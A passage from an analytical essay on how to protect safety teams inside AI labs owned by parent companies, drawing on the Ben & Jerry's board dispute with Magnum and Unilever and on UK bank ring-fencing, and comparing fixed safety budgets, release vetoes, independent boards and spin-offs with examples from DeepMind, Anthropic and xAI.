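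By late January six of the eight directors were gone. The remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever (Bloomberg Law, *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud*, 2026). Board members also accused Magnum of blocking their choice of a new director (Look, *Ben & Jerry's Board Members Say Magnum Blocked Appointment of New Director*). Magnum says the directors had become ineligible and that it acted within its contractual rights (ConfectioneryNews, *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry’s legal battle*, 2026). It said changing the board would preserve the social mission. Mittal called this "inverted logic" because preserving the mission was the board's whole purpose (post quoted in BakeryandSnacks, *Unilever faces defamation suit from former Ben & Jerry’s chair*, 2026).

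The court has mostly sided with the owners so far. On 21 August 2026, a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth (Stempel, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). He also made Magnum the main defendant in place of Unilever (Mishra, *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit*, 2026). In the rest of the case, which continues, the board accuses the owners of trying to stop funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the brand's charity. Ben Cohen, a co-founder of the company, is campaigning for Magnum to sell the brand (Fortune, *They ain't got no soul*, 2026).

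Unilever's agreement with Ben & Jerry's was in force for more than twenty years before the 2022 lawsuit, so it may well have restrained Unilever for a long time. But the Ben & Jerry's board's right to sue turned out to matter less than control over who sat on it. The court took 21 months to decide which claims it would hear, while under Magnum the board lost six of its eight directors in less than two months. A lawsuit that slow would come too late to stop an AI lab from releasing a model next week, unless a judge ordered the lab to wait while the case went on.

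### The fence around British retail banks

British banking groups can't remove the protection around their retail banks, because it is set by an Act of Parliament. After the 2008 financial crisis, the government wanted to stop losses in investment banking from endangering ordinary people's deposits. Since January 2019, large banking groups have had to keep their retail business in a separate company with its own capital and readily available cash. That company can't do most kinds of investment banking, and regulators restrict its dealings with the rest of the group. The five groups with such a company are Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander.

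The government-commissioned Ring-fencing and Proprietary Trading Independent Review (2022) concluded that ring-fencing had helped make retail banking safer and easier to supervise, and found no sign of banks "tunnelling under" the fence. However, it credited other reforms with reducing the chance that taxpayers would have to rescue a failing bank. The investment banks outside the fence were also more vulnerable to a sudden loss of funding than the retail banks inside it.

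The costs seem modest, though nobody has isolated them very well. In 2011 the commission that proposed the fence expected its reforms to cost the industry £4 billion to £7 billion, Retail Banker International reported, but that figure covered the whole package, including higher capital requirements. The 2022 review found that the costs of making the change and complying with it were close to official estimates. It found little effect on competition, although some research attributed about 10% of the fall in mortgage margins between 2013 and 2019 to the fence.

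A less visible cost is that the investment bank can't use the retail bank's deposits. HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026) cites research that retail deposits cost these groups about 0.7 percentage points less than money from financial markets between 2010 and 2019. At that rate, a group kept from using a hypothetical £50 billion of deposits outside the fence would pay an extra £350 million a year for funding. Banks therefore have a lasting reason to ask for a weaker fence.

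The government has given them some of what they wanted. In 2025 it raised the threshold at which a bank must ring-fence from £25 billion to £35 billion of core deposits. In May 2026 it proposed letting retail banks do some currently forbidden business, worth up to 10% of one measure of their assets, and moving detailed rules from legislation to the regulator. But it refused to let cash and funding move more freely across the fence without safeguards, according to PwC's *HMT sets out Ring-Fencing Review findings* (2026). The main legislative changes still need a new Act. Parliament and regulators can therefore weaken the fence over time, but a bank can't do so on its own in a bad quarter.

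An AI lab couldn't simply copy this arrangement, because its money comes from the parent. A retail bank has plenty of deposits, and the fence stops the rest of the group from taking them. A safety team earns nothing, so a fence that only stopped transfers would leave it without funds. The team would need a rule that makes the parent pay and another that stops the parent from using the payments to control it.

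The bank rules also depend on a clear boundary between protected activities and the rest, yet regulators came to regard some investment banking outside the fence as critical to the economy. Similarly, a lab might give special protection to its tests for biological weapons, and the next serious danger might come from its coding agents.

### Four devices

The table compares four ways to protect safety work inside a lab with a parent company. A spin-off here means separating the whole lab from the parent, since a safety team alone would have no models to test.

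| Device | Who can undo it | What it costs the parent | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of the lab's budget | The parent, unless a contract or law sets the share | Products and research that the money would have paid for | Money |
| Veto over releases | Whoever can replace the veto's holder or release the model anyway | Sales lost during delays | Decisions about release |
| Independent board with power to sue | The parent, if it controls who can be a director | Legal fees and less freedom to change plans | Mostly decisions, and money if the contract promises it |
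| Spin-off | A later buyer | Control of the lab and its future profits | Decisions, but only from the old parent |

A promise to spend a fixed share of a lab's budget on safety is easy to make because the parent can change what it counts as safety. Suppose a lab with a budget of 100 spends 4 on safety and promises to spend 10. If it relabels 6 of its existing spending on product reliability as safety, it keeps the promise without spending any more. To prevent this, someone outside the lab has to define safety spending and inspect the accounts. Even then, the lab can ignore what the safety team finds.

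A safety veto costs the parent nothing in most years, but it can become very expensive when a serious problem delays a release. Suppose each month of delay costs the parent 50, and overriding the veto would cost it 60 in lawsuits, resignations and bad publicity. The parent will accept a delay of about five weeks. If the safety team finds a problem that takes three months to fix, waiting would cost 150, so the parent is better off overriding the veto. A veto that the parent can override is therefore weakest against the most serious problems. The veto holder also needs some control over the release itself. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI, probably because nothing physically prevented it.

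The directors of an independent board need protection from the people they oversee. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five members have no financial stake in the company, can choose a growing number of directors and eventually a majority. The Future of Life Institute notes that a large enough majority of stockholders can change this arrangement. Getting that majority may be hard when thousands of investors own the shares, but a parent that owns all of them could make the change alone. To prevent this, a lab with a parent would need a contract or law that outsiders could enforce, and a board that chose its own successors.

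Writing a public purpose into a lab's charter gives even less protection. xAI did this in 2023 by becoming a benefit corporation. It dropped that status in May 2024, while it was a stand-alone lab, but a year later it was still claiming in court to be a benefit corporation.

A spin-off is the hardest arrangement to undo, but it also ends the parent's subsidy. Studies of ordinary spin-offs found that investment followed business prospects more closely afterwards, but this doesn't show that a spin-off would protect work that earns nothing. The lab could start with an endowment. A safety programme costing $1 billion a year would need about $20 billion, assuming the fund could safely spend 5% a year. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation had a stake in OpenAI worth about $130 billion in October 2025, so a fund that large is conceivable. But the value of such a stake depends on the lab's commercial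 success, so a long delay could shrink the fund meant to pay for it.

Google has supported a more limited separation. In August 2026 its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with several colleagues to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. Google will invest in it and provide its cloud computing, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Dean said the new company might make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interests. Google gave up control of these researchers' work but kept control of DeepMind, so it gave up much less than it would by spinning off the lab.

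For a lab that stays with its parent, the best protection is probably a fixed budget and a veto held by people the parent can't replace, both enforceable by a regulator or court. Few parents would volunteer for this. They have most reason to agree when they want to buy a lab that has other offers, as DeepMind reportedly had in 2014. When SpaceX bought xAI, Elon Musk controlled both sides, so nobody could demand such terms.

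### Would a protected safety team lose its influence?

Product teams may not talk to a safety team that the parent can't control. Engineers could treat it as an outside inspector, show it finished models and keep their early doubts to themselves. Similarly, DeepMind Health's reviewers couldn't be told about confidential matters elsewhere in Alphabet because they weren't bound by confidentiality agreements. Safety researchers who work beside product engineers can often fix a problem before anyone needs a veto.

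Hassabis's career at Google once seemed to support this view. He didn't get legal independence for DeepMind, but in 2023 he became head of Google's combined AI lab, where he had far more influence over its products than the founder of a separate research institute would have. In August 2026 he gave up that job to become the lab's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Pichai and doesn't have the title of chief executive.

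In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), employees said this moved power from London to Google's headquarters and reduced the lab's independence. Google denied it and said the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Either way, people whose influence comes from their job can lose it when the job changes. The change came after the lab's main new model had missed several release dates. One engineer said Google usually responded to poor performance by reorganising and reallocating computing power. If that is right, a safety team that relied on friendly managers could lose them just when pressure to release was greatest.

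Less senior staff have even less to rely on. Alex Turner, who worked on safety at DeepMind for more than two years, spent months trying to stop Google from agreeing to unrestricted military uses of its AI. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he writes that he asked many respected senior people to act and that nearly all declined. He resigned in June 2026, after Google signed its deal with the Pentagon. Some of his London colleagues are now trying to form a union, which could give them bargaining power that doesn't depend on a manager's goodwill. Google has declined to recognise the union voluntarily.

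This record probably overrepresents failures, because when a researcher quietly persuades a product team to run another month of tests, nobody resigns and no newspaper reports it. Turner's campaign also concerned a government contract, where a safety researcher has less authority than on a technical question. A veto would still help when safety conflicts with something executives at headquarters badly want, because persuasion is least reliable then.

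A lab can share some things with its parent and keep others separate. The British government now wants to let retail banks share more computer systems and back-office staff with their groups while keeping their funding separate. A lab could similarly let safety researchers work inside product teams and see models early, but fund their pay, promotions and computing power from a budget that product managers don't control. Someone other than the researchers or product managers would make the final decision on release, because researchers who work with a product team every day may find it hard to tell their colleagues to stop.
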